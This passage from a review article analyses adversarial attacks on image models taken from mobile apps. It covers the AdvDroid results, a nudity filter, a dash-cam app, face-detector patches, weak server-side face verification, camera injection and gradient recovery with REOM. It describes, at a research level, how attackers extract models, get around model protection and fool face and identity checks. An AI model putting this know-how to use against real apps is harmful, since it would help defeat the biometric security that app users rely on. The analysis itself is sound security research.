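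- It follows the result forwards until the app interprets it, for example in a list of cases with one label for each output number.

For 483 of the 960 models, a label file was in the same folder as the model. Another 43 apps used the numbering of a public image dataset, in which 1 might stand for "person". If the tool found no labels, it attacked the model with random starting images.

Next, AdvDroid collected pictures for each label from public collections and search engines. Search results are often wrong, so it checked the labels by running the pictures through the model. It kept only the pictures that the model classified with a confidence above 0.7, and it assigned a label to an output number only if more than 80% of the pictures with that output carried the label. For example, if 50 pictures produced output 3 and 45 of them came from a search for "apple", the tool would label output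 3 as apple. If only 35 came from that search, it would assign no label.

The researchers report that AdvDroid found 880 input sources, of which 853 were correct, and labels for 562 models, of which 509 were correct. It therefore identified the right input for 89% of the 960 models, but the labels needed to interpret the output for only 53%. The researchers also compared the extracted models with the originals running inside the apps, and 475 models (98.55% of those compared) gave nearly the same outputs in both places.

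*Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022), by other researchers, addresses the same obstacle. It describes a tool meant for app stores, which have trouble testing models automatically because the models are mixed in with ordinary code.

### When a model counted as defeated

AdvDroid picked 50 random pictures for each class that a model recognises. A model counted as defeated if a single algorithm could turn 80% of them into adversarial examples that produced any wrong answer. Each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

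Of the ten apps in the 2021 study, only the skin-cancer app would have met this rule, because it misjudged at least eight of its ten pictures under one algorithm. Of the three apps for which Huang and Chen gave rates, again only the skin-cancer app would have met it.

The rule is less strict in two other respects. Cao and colleagues judged that people can see changes of 16/255, and the researchers don't describe checking whether people noticed the alterations. They also don't mention excluding pictures that the model got wrong before the attack. If those pictures count, an attack on a model that is 80% accurate has to fool it on only 75% of the pictures it originally got right to reach the threshold.

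### Results by type of access

The researchers sorted the models by how much work they had to do before they could run an attack.

| How the researchers reached the model | Models | Defeated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ready to test | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Unprotected, input needed preparing | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| Protected, copied while the app was running | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Protected, queried inside the app | 33 | 9 | 27% |
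| Closed framework, queried inside the app | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 245 | 116 | 47% |

The low figure of 6.53% is 16 of the 245 models. Only 21 models could be tested without preparation, and the algorithms defeated 76% of those. The other 224 counted as failed attacks because nobody could yet run an attack on them. The figure shows how rarely an attacker can use standard attack software on an app's model straight away, and it is little evidence of whether the models resist altered pictures.

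Most of the rise in the attack success rate to 47.35% came from the 156 unprotected models whose input needed preparing. Attacks on these added 80 successes to the original 16, and attacks on the protected and closed models added 20.

The table below gives the number of models each algorithm defeated. A dash means the researchers didn't report a result for that algorithm in that group.

| Algorithm | Ready to test | Input needed preparing | Copied while running | Protected, queried | Closed, queried | Total |
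|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14 | 63 | 3 | – | – | 80 |
| PGD | 16 | 52 | 6 | – | – | 74 |
| DeepFool | 14 | 56 | 5 | – | – | 75 |
| BIM | 13 | 51 | 5 | – | – | 69 |
| MIM | 15 | 45 | 5 | – | – | 65 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 14 | 66 | 6 | – | – | 86 |
| NES | 9 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 43 |
| Boundary | 8 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 33 |
| Transfer | – | – | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The first six are white-box algorithms. MIM is the iterative method with momentum that Cao and colleagues call MIFGSM. The last three are black-box:

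- NES estimates the gradient from the model's confidence values, by running many slightly different copies of the picture and seeing which changes lower the confidence.
- The boundary attack uses only the label. It starts from a picture that the model already misjudges and moves it closer to the original while the answer stays wrong.
- The transfer attack trains a substitute on the model's answers, much like the student models in the attack on the ten apps.

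Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated 86 of the 204 models with reported white-box results, more than any other attack. The best attack varied from model to model. Among the 156 models whose input needed preparing, Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 14 that at least one other attack defeated.

The researchers also found that the models FGSM fooled most often tended to have more than ten classes and more than 100 layers. The link with classes is plausible, because a model with more classes has more wrong answers to push a picture towards, but they don't separate the effect of classes from that of layers.

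### Substitutes and queries compared

NES succeeded on 43 of 245 models and the transfer attack on 12 of 68, about 18% in each case. The transfer attack covers fewer models because Deng and colleagues didn't use it on the unprotected ones. They call NES the most effective of the three black-box methods because of its higher total.

The two attacks each defeated 12 of those 68 models: five copied while the app was running, four protected models queried inside the app and three closed ones. NES's whole lead comes from the 31 unprotected models it defeated. The boundary attack defeated 13 of the 68.

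The transfer attack's 12 successes out of 68 (18%) aren't comparable with the 66.60% that Cao and colleagues reported, because their figure is a share of pictures. The substitutes also differed. Deng and colleagues used a 152-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, and in Cao and colleagues' comparison on the fruit app, ResNets performed much worse as student models than VGGs.

The transfer attack was also slow. AdvDroid took an average of 62 minutes per black-box model to make the altered pictures, with up to 100,000 queries to train the substitute. A white-box attack took under three minutes, but for an attacker working on his own phone, the only drawback of the slower attack is the extra time.

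### How far encryption and licences got in the way

Developers had encrypted or obfuscated the models in 70 apps, and the researchers could extract models from only 13 of these apps (18.57%). They succeeded with 241 of the 246 unprotected apps. They attribute 23 of the 57 failures on protected apps to obfuscation and the other 34 to encryption, though elsewhere they count only 23 apps that encrypt their models.

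Protection looks stronger in these results than in other surveys. *NeuroDeX* cites a figure of 66% for apps that protected their models but still had them extracted, compared with 19% here. DeMistify, a later tool described in a review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%) and could get around licence checks. The 1,511 presumably include apps without protection, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, part of the difficulty in 2022 was probably due to AdvDroid's limitations and would not have stopped a better tool.

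Licence checks also hindered the researchers. They found 47 apps, all with closed-framework models, that check whether the user or the app has permission to run the model. They couldn't query the models in 35 of these apps because they couldn't get a valid licence or token.

Protection doesn't fully explain why the algorithms defeated 54% of the unprotected models but only 27% of the protected ones. Encryption was no longer an obstacle for the 27 protected models that the researchers copied, and they could try all nine algorithms. They still defeated only seven of those models. The copied models may have done different tasks from the unprotected ones, or the researchers may have known less about their inputs and labels.

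Some developers had also protected their models badly. One app kept the decryption key as plain text in its code, and another contained both an encrypted and an unencrypted copy of its model. The researchers reported seven such problems to the companies. One company confirmed its problem, and four apps were fixed in newer versions.

### Quantized models

Of the 587 copies that the researchers could load outside the app, developers had quantized 238 (40.55%), mostly to 8-bit integers. To measure the effect on attacks, the researchers took 20 unquantized models from apps, made a quantized version of each and attacked both with the six white-box algorithms. They raised the budget from 0 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001. At 0.02, the share of pictures that fooled the model was 5 to 10% lower for the quantized versions, apparently in percentage points. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the difference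 was 1 to 2%.

The researchers conclude that quantization makes a model somewhat more robust, and they attribute this to gradient masking. Rounding turns a smooth function into small steps, so the gradient may be zero or misleading even where a harmful change exists nearby. But masking mainly makes such changes harder to find. The model may still misclassify the altered pictures if an attacker finds them another way, and the small drop in success for Carlini and Wagner's attack suggests that this is often the case. The researchers argue that this attack depends little on gradients, although it does use them.

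The test also used budgets only up to 0.02, a third of the main experiment's maximum of 0.06. A gap of a few points at 0.02 may shrink or vanish at 0.06, where most algorithms can better compensate for a poor gradient.

When the attacker had only the model's answers, quantization increased the number of queries needed to train a substitute. A substitute for a quantized model needed 32,500 queries to reach the level that a substitute for the unquantized version reached after 13,333. The gap between the two narrowed with more queries. The extra queries would slow down an attacker working on his own phone, and could matter more if something limited how many he could make.

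The researchers also found that adversarial examples made on unquantized models transfer poorly to quantized ones. This would weaken attacks through a public base model when only the app's copy is quantized. The researchers cite two earlier studies that also found quantized networks harder to attack and one that found otherwise, which they discount because it rests mainly on two models.

### Three defences on 20 models

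No app in the set seemed to use a defence aimed at adversarial examples. The researchers therefore tested three kinds of defence, with two methods of each, on 20 models at a budget of 0.03.

Adversarial training means retraining the model on altered pictures with their correct labels. The researchers used PGD-AT, which trains on pictures altered by PGD, and TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against stable answers on altered ones. Input transformation changes each picture slightly before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the alteration. They tried JPEG compression and Pixel Deflection, which moves some pixels around and then smooths the picture. The table gives the share of pictures that still fooled the model.

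| Attack | No defence | PGD-AT | TRADES | JPEG compression | Pixel Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.8% | 53.7% | 45.6% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| DeepFool | 92.9% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 69.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.2% | 71.2% | 57.9% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| Average | 93.0% | 60.5% | 50.4% | 83.8% | 68.2% |

On average, adversarial training cut the attacks' success rate by 37.5 percentage points and input transformation cut it by 17.0. Of the two transformations, Pixel Deflection cut the rate by about 25 points and JPEG compression by only 9. Even with TRADES, the best method, half of the altered pictures still worked.

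The third kind of defence tries to recognise altered pictures and reject them. The researchers tested two detectors, Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID) and Kernel Density Estimation (KDE), which both compare the features a picture produces inside the model with those of other pictures. They scored each detector by ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing. LID averaged 82.1% and KDE 71.5%. At those levels, a detector that caught most altered pictures would also reject many ordinary ones.

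The defences took a modest amount of time. Adversarial training took 2.8 hours per model. Input transformation needed no training and added 0.03 seconds per picture. The detectors took 1.2 hours to train and added half a second per picture. The researchers warn that all these defences can make an app worse on ordinary pictures, but they don't report how much accuracy the 20 models lost, which a developer would need to know before choosing a defence.

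The results may also overstate how well the defences work. In describing the drop, the researchers say that adversarial examples "cease to be effective", which suggests that they made the pictures on the original models and reused them on the defended ones. An attacker with a copy of the defended app could make new pictures against it that take the transformation or detector into account.

### Audio and text models among the 245

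The researchers write that they attacked only image models because they had too few of the other kinds. But the 960 copies include 126 audio models, 79 text models and 80 whose input they couldn't identify. Removing duplicates from all 960 left the 245, which the results table divides into the same 177 unprotected, 60 protected and 8 closed models as the full count. The 245 must therefore include some audio and text models, which were not attacked and so could only count as undefeated.

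The number of image models among the 245 matters for interpreting the headline figure. If image models made up the same share of the distinct models as of the copies (70.31%), there would be about 172 of them, and the 116 defeated models would be 67% of the image models rather than 47% of all the models. The true share could be higher or lower, because the copies of popular face models may distort the proportions.

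The defence test supports the view that the main result understates the danger to image models. Without a defence, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the 20 models with 99.2% of the pictures on average. The average could not have been above 99% if any model had misjudged fewer than 80% of its pictures, so the attack must have defeated all 20 under the study's own rule. It did so at half the budget of the main test, where it defeated only 86 of 204 models.

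The researchers write that they chose the 20 at random, but a random draw from the 204 would almost never contain only models that this attack defeated. They probably drew from models on which white-box attacks worked properly, which would exclude those that were undefeated only because they were unsuitable for the test. The defence results therefore apply to easily attacked models, not to app models in general.

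The researchers' page for the *Real-world Model Dataset* lists the fields stored for each of the 245 models, including its task and attack result. People who want the files have to request them by email and show an academic or company affiliation.

### White-box results without gradients

The other puzzle concerns TFLite, the framework of 128 of the 245 models. Like Huang and Chen, Deng and colleagues write that TFLite models give no gradients and could not be converted back. TFLite had gained support in late 2021 for training on the phone, which requires gradients, but none of the models they collected used it. They also write that AdvDroid runs white-box algorithms where it can compute gradients and black-box ones otherwise.

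The results table doesn't fit this description. Of the 177 unprotected models, 98 were in TFLite format and 79 were in other formats, yet Carlini and Wagner's attack, one of the white-box algorithms, defeated 80. At least one of those must have been a TFLite model. The real number is almost certainly much larger, because otherwise the attack would have had to defeat nearly every unprotected model in the other formats.

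The researchers come closest to explaining this when they write that they re-implemented existing transfer attacks in their own toolbox to handle TFLite. This may mean that they ran FGSM, PGD and the other attacks on a different model that provided gradients, then tested the resulting images on the TFLite model. If so, they would have listed the results under each algorithm's name, which would also explain why the transfer row is empty for unprotected models. For apps with an unmodified MobileNet, the other model could have been the public original, which has the same weights, and the attack would then have been close to a true white-box one.

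Of the 156 models whose input needed preparing, FGSM defeated 63 and PGD defeated 52. With accurate gradients, PGD's many steps should do at least as well as FGSM's single step, as they did on the 21 models that were ready to test. PGD's weaker result here also suggests that for many models the gradients were a poor guide, either because they came from a different model or because rounding had distorted them.

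If so, the study measured how well a mix of direct and borrowed attacks works on app models, and an attacker with the true gradients could expect to defeat more of the models. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier work on app models may have underestimated the danger for this reason, and set out to compute the gradients on the apps' own weights.

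## Attacks on a nudity filter, a dash-cam app and face checks

Besides their bulk test of 245 models, Deng and colleagues describe attacks on three individual models: a nudity filter, a traffic-light reader and a face detector. All three attacks worked on digital pictures. The researchers suggest two would also work on the road or in front of a camera, but they didn't test this.

Their collection also includes 23 face-recognition models and 14 identity-card models, but they publish no success rates for these. No other study published from 2022 to 2026 appears to have tested adversarial images on a face or document model taken from an Android app. The closest studies either attacked the face unlock built into phones or got past an app's face check without fooling its model.

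### A nudity filter in 19 apps

Deng and colleagues found a model file called "Nsfw.pb" in 19 social and video apps, one of which had more than ten million installs. The model labels each picture safe for work or not. They altered a harmless picture of a dog until the model labelled it unsafe. They computed the changes on the app's own model, so the test doesn't show whether images altered using a public model would also fool it.

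They used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, with an ε of 0.14. That allows a change of about 36 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value, more than twice the bulk test's limit of 16, and Cao and colleagues judged even 16 visible. If DeepFool needed all 36, the model resisted the attack on this picture fairly well, but 0.14 may have been only an upper limit.

The example also shows the error that is less useful to an attacker, a harmless picture labelled unsafe. Someone could use this to get other people's pictures blocked, but the obvious reason to attack a nudity filter is to get a nude picture labelled safe. Deng and colleagues show no example of that. Their result is little evidence that it would work, because unsafe pictures may lie much further from the model's decision boundary than the dog picture did.

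A sender could simply disable the filter in his own copy of the app, but the paper gives two reasons to alter the picture instead. The server or the recipient's phone may run a filter too, and many apps check whether someone has modified them. An altered picture could pass every filter that uses the same model. The recipient's phone probably uses the same model because it runs the same app, but the server may use a different one.

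### Traffic lights in a dash-cam app

Nexar, a dash-cam app, had about a million downloads at the time. Its model detects traffic lights in the camera's pictures and outputs red, yellow, green or empty. The researchers treated it as a black box. They collected pictures from the internet, trained a substitute MobileNet on the app's outputs for 50,000 queries, and used the substitute to alter ten pictures. Each was meant to produce a particular wrong output, and eight of them did so in Nexar's model.

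This is the only one of the three cases in which the pictures had to transfer from a surrogate. It is also stricter than the earlier studies in one respect, because the attackers chose the wrong answer in advance, while Huang and Chen counted any wrong answer. But with only four outputs, the attackers had three wrong answers to choose from.

Ten pictures give a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval for the true rate of 49% to 94%. Deng and colleagues don't report how much they changed the pictures or which answers they aimed for. The target answers matter because turning a red light green would be far more dangerous than turning an empty road into a yellow light. They may also have picked Nexar as an example because the attack worked there. In the bulk test, the transfer attack worked on only 12 of the 68 models they tried it on.

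The researchers imagine an attacker putting an altered stop sign or red light on the back of a car to mislead a driver behind who uses the app into a wrong decision. The stop sign can't work as described, because the model has no output for stop signs. An altered red light might work, but so might an ordinary picture of a red light, and the researchers tested neither on a road. The driver would also have to trust the app over the view through the windscreen.

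### A patch that hid a face

The third model, MTCNN, is a published face detector that Deng and colleagues found in 31 apps. It runs three small networks in sequence. The first proposes areas that might contain a face, and the other two reject the false ones. An attacker can hide a face by making any one of the three miss it.

The researchers tested it in one app, TrafficPerson, by running its detector inside the app. They pasted a random patch of 20 by 20 pixels onto the face in a picture and changed the patch's pixels over 5,000 rounds. This produced five pictures in which the detector no longer found the face. They used no surrogate model because they could query the detector as often as they liked.

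The paper doesn't report how many pictures were tried, so the five successes don't give a success rate. It also doesn't report how much of each face the patch covered, or whether a plain grey patch of the same size would have hidden the face. On a small face, 20 pixels could cover the eyes and nose, and then almost any sticker might hide it.

Deng and colleagues write that the patched pictures could be used in a physical attack, but a printed patch would have to work from different angles and in different light. It might not do so if the researchers fitted each patch to a single photograph. The other 30 apps may contain the same weights, in which case a patch made for one app could work on all of them, but the researchers tested only TrafficPerson.

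### Face and identity-card models without a success rate

Deng and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30% of their 245 models do security-critical work. The largest groups are face recognition and identity cards, followed by road conditions with three models and malware detection with two. The paper reports success rates by type of access and by algorithm, but not by task, and it doesn't refer readers to its appendices for results by task.

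Anyone who obtains the *Real-world Model Dataset* files could calculate a rate for the 23 face models, but the dataset's public page gives none.

Four of the eight closed-framework models came from SenseTime and Megvii, and account for 216 of the 960 copies. The two companies also supply face-checking software to hundreds of apps. The attacks defeated four of the eight closed models, but the researchers don't say which ones.

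In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues list eight works on adversarial attacks against on-device models, but they don't describe any of them as a test of face or document checks.

### Hidden, unrecognised or accepted as someone else

Even a published rate for the 23 face models would be hard to interpret, because a face check can go wrong at several steps. Before accepting someone, an app typically has to find a face in the picture (face detection), decide that it belongs to a live person and not a photograph (liveness detection), and match it with the account owner's face (face verification).

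The patch in TrafficPerson defeated detection. That helps people who want to avoid detection by a camera, but it doesn't help an attacker get into an app that must detect a face before it lets anyone in.

Verification works by comparing features. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, describe the usual rule. A network f turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system accepts two pictures a and b as the same person if

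f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖) > δ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and δ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Yang and colleagues distinguish two attacks on this rule. In dodging, the attacker lowers the similarity so that the system fails to recognise someone. In impersonation, he raises it so that the system mistakes him for a particular person.

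Suppose the threshold is 0.5, two photographs of Alice have a similarity of 0.8, and a photograph of Bob has a similarity of 0.1 to Alice's. To dodge, Alice has to bring 0.8 below 0.5, and any change that makes her features less like her own helps. To impersonate her, Bob has to bring 0.1 above 0.5 by moving his features towards hers. Impersonation is usually harder, but Bob needs it to get into her account.

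Deng and colleagues counted an altered picture as a success if it produced any wrong answer. For a face-recognition model, that standard is closer to dodging recognition than to impersonating someone, so even a high success rate wouldn't show that strangers could get into people's accounts.

Face verification could in principle suit attacks through public models very well. An app can enrol a new person by storing the features of that person's face, without retraining the network. A developer could therefore use a public face network unchanged, and an attacker could compute adversarial pictures on the same weights. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 models were public.

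### Digital pictures and real faces

In a digital attack, the attacker changes an image's pixel values and gives the file to the model. In a physical attack, he changes something in the world, such as a sign or his own face, and a camera takes the picture. Printing, distance, angle and light can erase a change of a few brightness steps, so physical attacks usually rely on a visible object such as a patch or a pair of glasses.

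Some face-recognition systems are even harder to attack because they have depth or infrared cameras as well as an ordinary one. A flat printed patch shows up clearly in the depth and infrared pictures. Yang and colleagues therefore 3D-printed a piece of an altered face that the attacker sticks onto his own. They computed its shape and colours using a substitute face-recognition model and a photograph of the victim.

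Changing thousands of surface points separately gave shapes that fitted the substitute model but transferred poorly. The attack instead changed 224 numbers that describe a face's identity, expression and texture in a standard statistical model of human faces. The result stays close to a plausible face, and it transferred better to systems the attackers couldn't inspect.

They tried the printed pieces on two phones and two access-control systems, and report unlocking phones and getting past access control. This is the published test closest to the surrogate attacks on apps, but it targeted the phones' own unlocking systems rather than models inside apps, and they didn't extract a model from the phones.

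Attackers often don't need a surrogate model. IOActive (2022), a security company, tested face recognition on several devices with methods that included 3D masks built from ordinary photographs. It got past the check on every device for at least one participant. This standard is lenient, like that of the 2021 app study, because a device counts as fooled even if it rejected the fake faces of all the other participants.

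Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* (April 2026) reports that the consumer organisation Which? found simple, cheap fakes could still fool most Android phones with face unlock. Printed photographs generally didn't fool iPhones, which sense depth, or some newer Google Pixel phones. None of these fakes were adversarial examples, which an attacker has no reason to compute if a printed photograph unlocks the phone.

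### What a server changes

A phone checks the user's face locally to unlock, but a bank or payment app usually involves a server. Wang (2023) described three ways to divide the work between the phone and the server in *The Living Dead*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

| Arrangement | Liveness detection | Face comparison | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | phone | phone | devices other than users' own phones |
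| Mixed | phone, then server | server | most popular in mobile apps |
| Cloud | server, with the phone only guiding the user | server | some mobile apps |

In the mixed arrangement the phone sends less data, one to three pictures instead of a whole video. An attacker can copy the liveness model from the app, but the network that compares faces and the owner's enrolled picture are on the server. Fooling the liveness model therefore gets the attacker past only the first check.

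Deng and colleagues found an exception, an app that computed a face's features on the phone and sent them to a server for recognition. An attacker who copied the model that computed these features would have the part of the recogniser needed to compute altered pictures. The developer had kept the model out of the app's package, and the app downloaded it when needed.

A bigger problem for the developer is that the attacker fully controls the phone he uses. To fool the skin-cancer and traffic-sign apps, he had to get an altered picture in front of someone else's camera, but with an identity check he can log in as the victim from his own phone and change what the app sends to the server. Wang concludes that nothing the phone does can be trusted.

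Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, measured how well real apps handled this. They searched 43,422 apps from May 2021 and found 2,213 that capture a face on the phone and verify it on a server. Only 78 of these came from Google Play, and the rest were from the app store of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. They analysed more than 80 apps by hand, covering the most common face-checking software, and could defeat the face check in every one.

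None of these attacks relied on adversarial examples. In eight of the 12 apps with detailed results, an attacker could pass the liveness check with his own face and then send the server a photograph of the victim, because the server didn't check that both steps involved the same face. In one app, the server did no liveness check, so the attacker could skip the phone's check and submit a photograph. The developers have since fixed these flaws.

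*Living a Lie* (2024) reports similar results from a study of 18 face-recognition libraries, the ready-made software that developers add to their apps. More than half had weak security. The researchers scanned 18,096 apps and found one of the libraries in 802, about 40% of which were affected. Attackers could exploit the flaws with few resources and without deepfakes.

These results help explain why adversarial images may be of little use against such apps. The attacker needs a photograph of the victim to compute an impersonation, and if the server doesn't repeat the app's liveness check, he can simply send that photograph. If the server does repeat the check, it uses its own model, which he can't copy. An adversarial example would be most useful when the attacker has to appear in person, moving and blinking, and be recognized as someone else. Yang and colleagues designed their printed face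 for this situation.

Digital attacks are also more realistic here than against a traffic-sign app. An attacker who controls the phone can replace the camera's picture with his own without printing anything, which security researchers call an injection attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the camera the hardest part to protect, because most phones have no secure camera hardware. In theory, all 12 apps they studied were vulnerable to this if the attacker could produce a good enough video of the victim.

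Checks on the server made the messaging app WeChat harder to attack. After Zhang and colleagues reported a flaw, its developers made the server check that the uploaded video and pictures showed the same face. The researchers still got through, because the server didn't test whether the video showed a live person. The developers then added a strong liveness check on the server, based on how a face reflects random colours from the screen. The researchers found a way to make the colours predictable, and the developers fixed that too. After three rounds, the researchers found the attacks very hard to carry out, but the server needed much more computing because it had to run AI models for every check.

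Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying the face on the phone instead, in protected hardware, where this is practical. The phone then uses a secret key stored in the same hardware to prove to the server that the check succeeded. A stranger would need the owner's phone as well as a way to fool its face check. But the server never receives an image of the face, so this design doesn't suit a bank that has to confirm who a new customer is.

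### Identity documents

For a new customer, the app usually has to check an identity document as well. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the typical steps on a phone. The app photographs the document, reads its contactless chip if it has one, and takes a selfie to compare with the portrait on the document.

It is unclear which of these steps the 14 identity-card models in Deng and colleagues' collection performed. Finding the card in the picture or reading the name on it is a different task from judging whether the card is genuine. Fooling a card reader might produce a wrong name or date, which a later check could catch, but fooling a forgery detector could let a fake card through.

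A document that fools a model may still have to pass several other checks. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, describes a chain of stages that ends with automated verification and human review. Changing the pixels in a picture of a card doesn't affect the card's chip, which proves its authenticity by cryptography. However, reading the chip takes suitable equipment, and many remote checks can't use the chip. Image models matter more in those checks because they depend on pictures.

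Regulators have so far concentrated on injection. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, the current version of ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, requires independent testing of how well a system detects injected face data. The paper investigates whether the phone's motion sensors could help, since a hand holding up a phone for a selfie moves in characteristic ways. Such a check relies on how the picture was taken rather than on its pixels, so it could catch an injected adversarial image without recognising the alteration. It would be less effective against a printed face, because the attacker would be holding the phone and taking a real selfie.

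## Attacks that compute gradients on the app's own weights

Most attacks on TFLite models used a surrogate because the TFLite software doesn't compute gradients. From 2022 on, several research groups rebuilt app models in a format that does give gradients, so they no longer needed a base model. When Zhou and colleagues computed changes to pictures on a model's own weights, the altered pictures fooled nine models 99% of the time on average, compared with 17% when they used a surrogate and the same limit on the change.

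### Turning a TFLite model back into a trainable one

Zhou and colleagues collected 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022, found TFLite software in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. They first tried to convert the models with two existing tools, one from TFLite to ONNX, an exchange format for neural networks, and the other from ONNX to PyTorch, which can compute gradients. This worked for only 16 of the 244 models.

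Most of the failures came from changes that make a model small and fast on a phone. A quantized model stores each weight as a whole number q, with a scale s and a zero point z, and the real weight is s × (q − z). With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128, a stored 178 stands for 0.02 × (178 − 128) = 1.0. The first converter writes this calculation into the network as an extra step, and PyTorch can't compute gradients for a layer that gets its weights that way.

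REOM, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, repairs the model between the two conversions. It calculates the weights in advance, stores them as ordinary decimals and deletes the extra step. It also replaces operations that exist only in phone software with combinations of ordinary ones. For instance, a quantized model divides the values passing between its layers by a scale, adds a zero point, cuts the result off at 0 and 255 and converts it to a whole number. REOM keeps all of these steps except the last. Converting to whole numbers has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so leaving it out gives the attacker a usable gradient. This avoids much of the masking that Deng and colleagues blamed for weaker attacks on quantized models.

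Some models contain operations that their developers wrote themselves or that TFLite has since dropped. For these, REOM looks for the operation with the most similar name, runs both on the same 100 random inputs and accepts the substitute if the outputs are close enough. This worked for six of 24 models. The other 18 were REOM's only failures, so it converted 226 of 244 models (92.6%). Zhou and colleagues don't mention removing identical copies. In the 2021 collection, about two-thirds of the models were copies of Google's own, so the 226 may include far fewer distinct models.

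The rebuilt models behaved almost exactly like the originals. Most of their outputs differed by less than a thousandth of the output range, and the accuracy of the nine models used in the attacks changed by at most 1.36 percentage points.

In 2022, *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* had already reported rebuilding 100 commercial models so that their gradients could be computed, and finding 56% of them vulnerable. The tool, which the same researchers later described in *TIM*, also recovers the code that prepares the model's input and interprets its output, so a tester can run the whole process outside the app. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, TIM found potential weaknesses to adversarial attacks in 47% of the commercial apps it tested. Both figures are model success rates, while the 99% is a sample success rate.

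### Own weights against a surrogate

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on nine image classifiers, some from the 2021 study and some from TensorFlow Hub. They altered only pictures that the model had classified correctly, and they limited the total distance between the original and altered pictures to 0.01, 0.1 or 1. For comparison, they used a fine-tuned public model as the surrogate for each target.

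The table gives the share of pictures that fooled each model with PGD, in percent. The results with BIM were nearly the same.

| Model | Own weights, distance 0.01 | Own weights, 0.1 | Own weights, 1 | Surrogate, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2.90 | 28.12 | 99.55 | 4.02 |
| Skin cancer | 1.91 | 20.58 | 100.00 | 3.02 |
| ImageNet categories | 89.03 | 96.14 | 99.65 | 10.23 |
| Sign language | 0.60 | 31.05 | 100.00 | 12.42 |
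| Plants | 72.31 | 80.40 | 99.92 | 41.40 |
| Cassava disease | 57.97 | 67.11 | 99.87 | 30.86 |
| Plant disease | 0.80 | 14.79 | 100.00 | 1.96 |
| Insects | 41.82 | 53.77 | 96.27 | 23.89 |
| Birds | 56.00 | 67.99 | 99.49 | 27.72 |
| Average | 35.93 | 51.11 | 99.42 | 17.28 |

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that attackers can raise the success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both figures are for the ImageNet model alone. On four of the nine models (fruit, skin cancer, sign language and plant disease), the attack on the model's own weights at 0.01 did worse than the surrogate attack at 1. Comparing the two attacks at equal distance is fairer, and there the attack on the model's own weights did better for every model and budget.

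The ImageNet model is also an odd choice for the headline. It sorts pictures into public categories, so a public model with the same or nearly the same weights may well exist, and it would have been an almost perfect surrogate. The surrogate's 10.23% suggests that the researchers used a different model.

An attacker with the model's own gradients can also choose which wrong label the model gives. At a distance of 1, PGD produced a label chosen in advance for between 72% and nearly 100% of the pictures, depending on the model. Attacks computed on the surrogate did so for at most 11%. Huang and Chen's two-class copy didn't let the attacker choose the label, which limited its use against the banknote app. Having the model's own weights would largely solve that problem, though the attacker would still have to make the change work on a real note in front of a camera.

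### Changes too small for a picture file

The two smaller budgets are probably too small to matter outside the laboratory. An ordinary picture file stores each pixel value as a whole brightness step from 0 to 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a picture has 150,528 of them, a total distance of 0.01 spread evenly changes each value by less than a hundredth of a step, so saving the picture would erase the change. Even if the attacker concentrated the change, at most 26 values could move the half step needed to survive rounding. Zhou and colleagues don't describe saving their pictures as files before testing them.

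At a distance of 1, the average change is about two-thirds of a step, so part of it would survive. People couldn't see a change of that size, and an attacker could easily make it larger. The result at this distance is therefore the one that matters in practice.

The surrogate attack would also work better if larger changes were allowed. Cao and colleagues allowed a change of 12/255 per value, a total distance of up to about 18, and their surrogates fooled the ten apps with 66.60% of the pictures. Surrogate attacks can therefore do better than the 17% in this comparison. The gap between the two methods is widest for tiny changes and shrinks as the allowed change grows.

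### What an Android model gave away about its iOS twin

In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) used an Android app to attack its iPhone version. The most common model format in the iOS apps they collected was Apple's Core ML. They write that outsiders can read the structure of a Core ML model but can hardly extract its weights. However, many companies also publish their app for Android, where they may ship the same model as a readable TFLite file.

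The researchers collected 2,907 iOS apps up to September 2022, of which 334 contained 1,883 working models. They compared each app with its Android version and found 332 of the models (17.63%) in both. For 270 of these, the format also matched, so an attacker gains nothing from the Android app. The other 62 were TFLite models on Android and Core ML models on iOS, with the same structure and weights, so the Android file contains exactly what the iOS file is supposed to hide. These 62 make up about 3% of all the iOS models and a tenth of the 638 in Core ML format.

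The researchers attacked an iOS model by taking the weights from its Android counterpart, rebuilding the network layer by layer in PyTorch, and using the rebuilt copy to alter pictures. They then tested the pictures on both app models. The method does not need a pretrained public model, so it also works on models that a developer trained from scratch.

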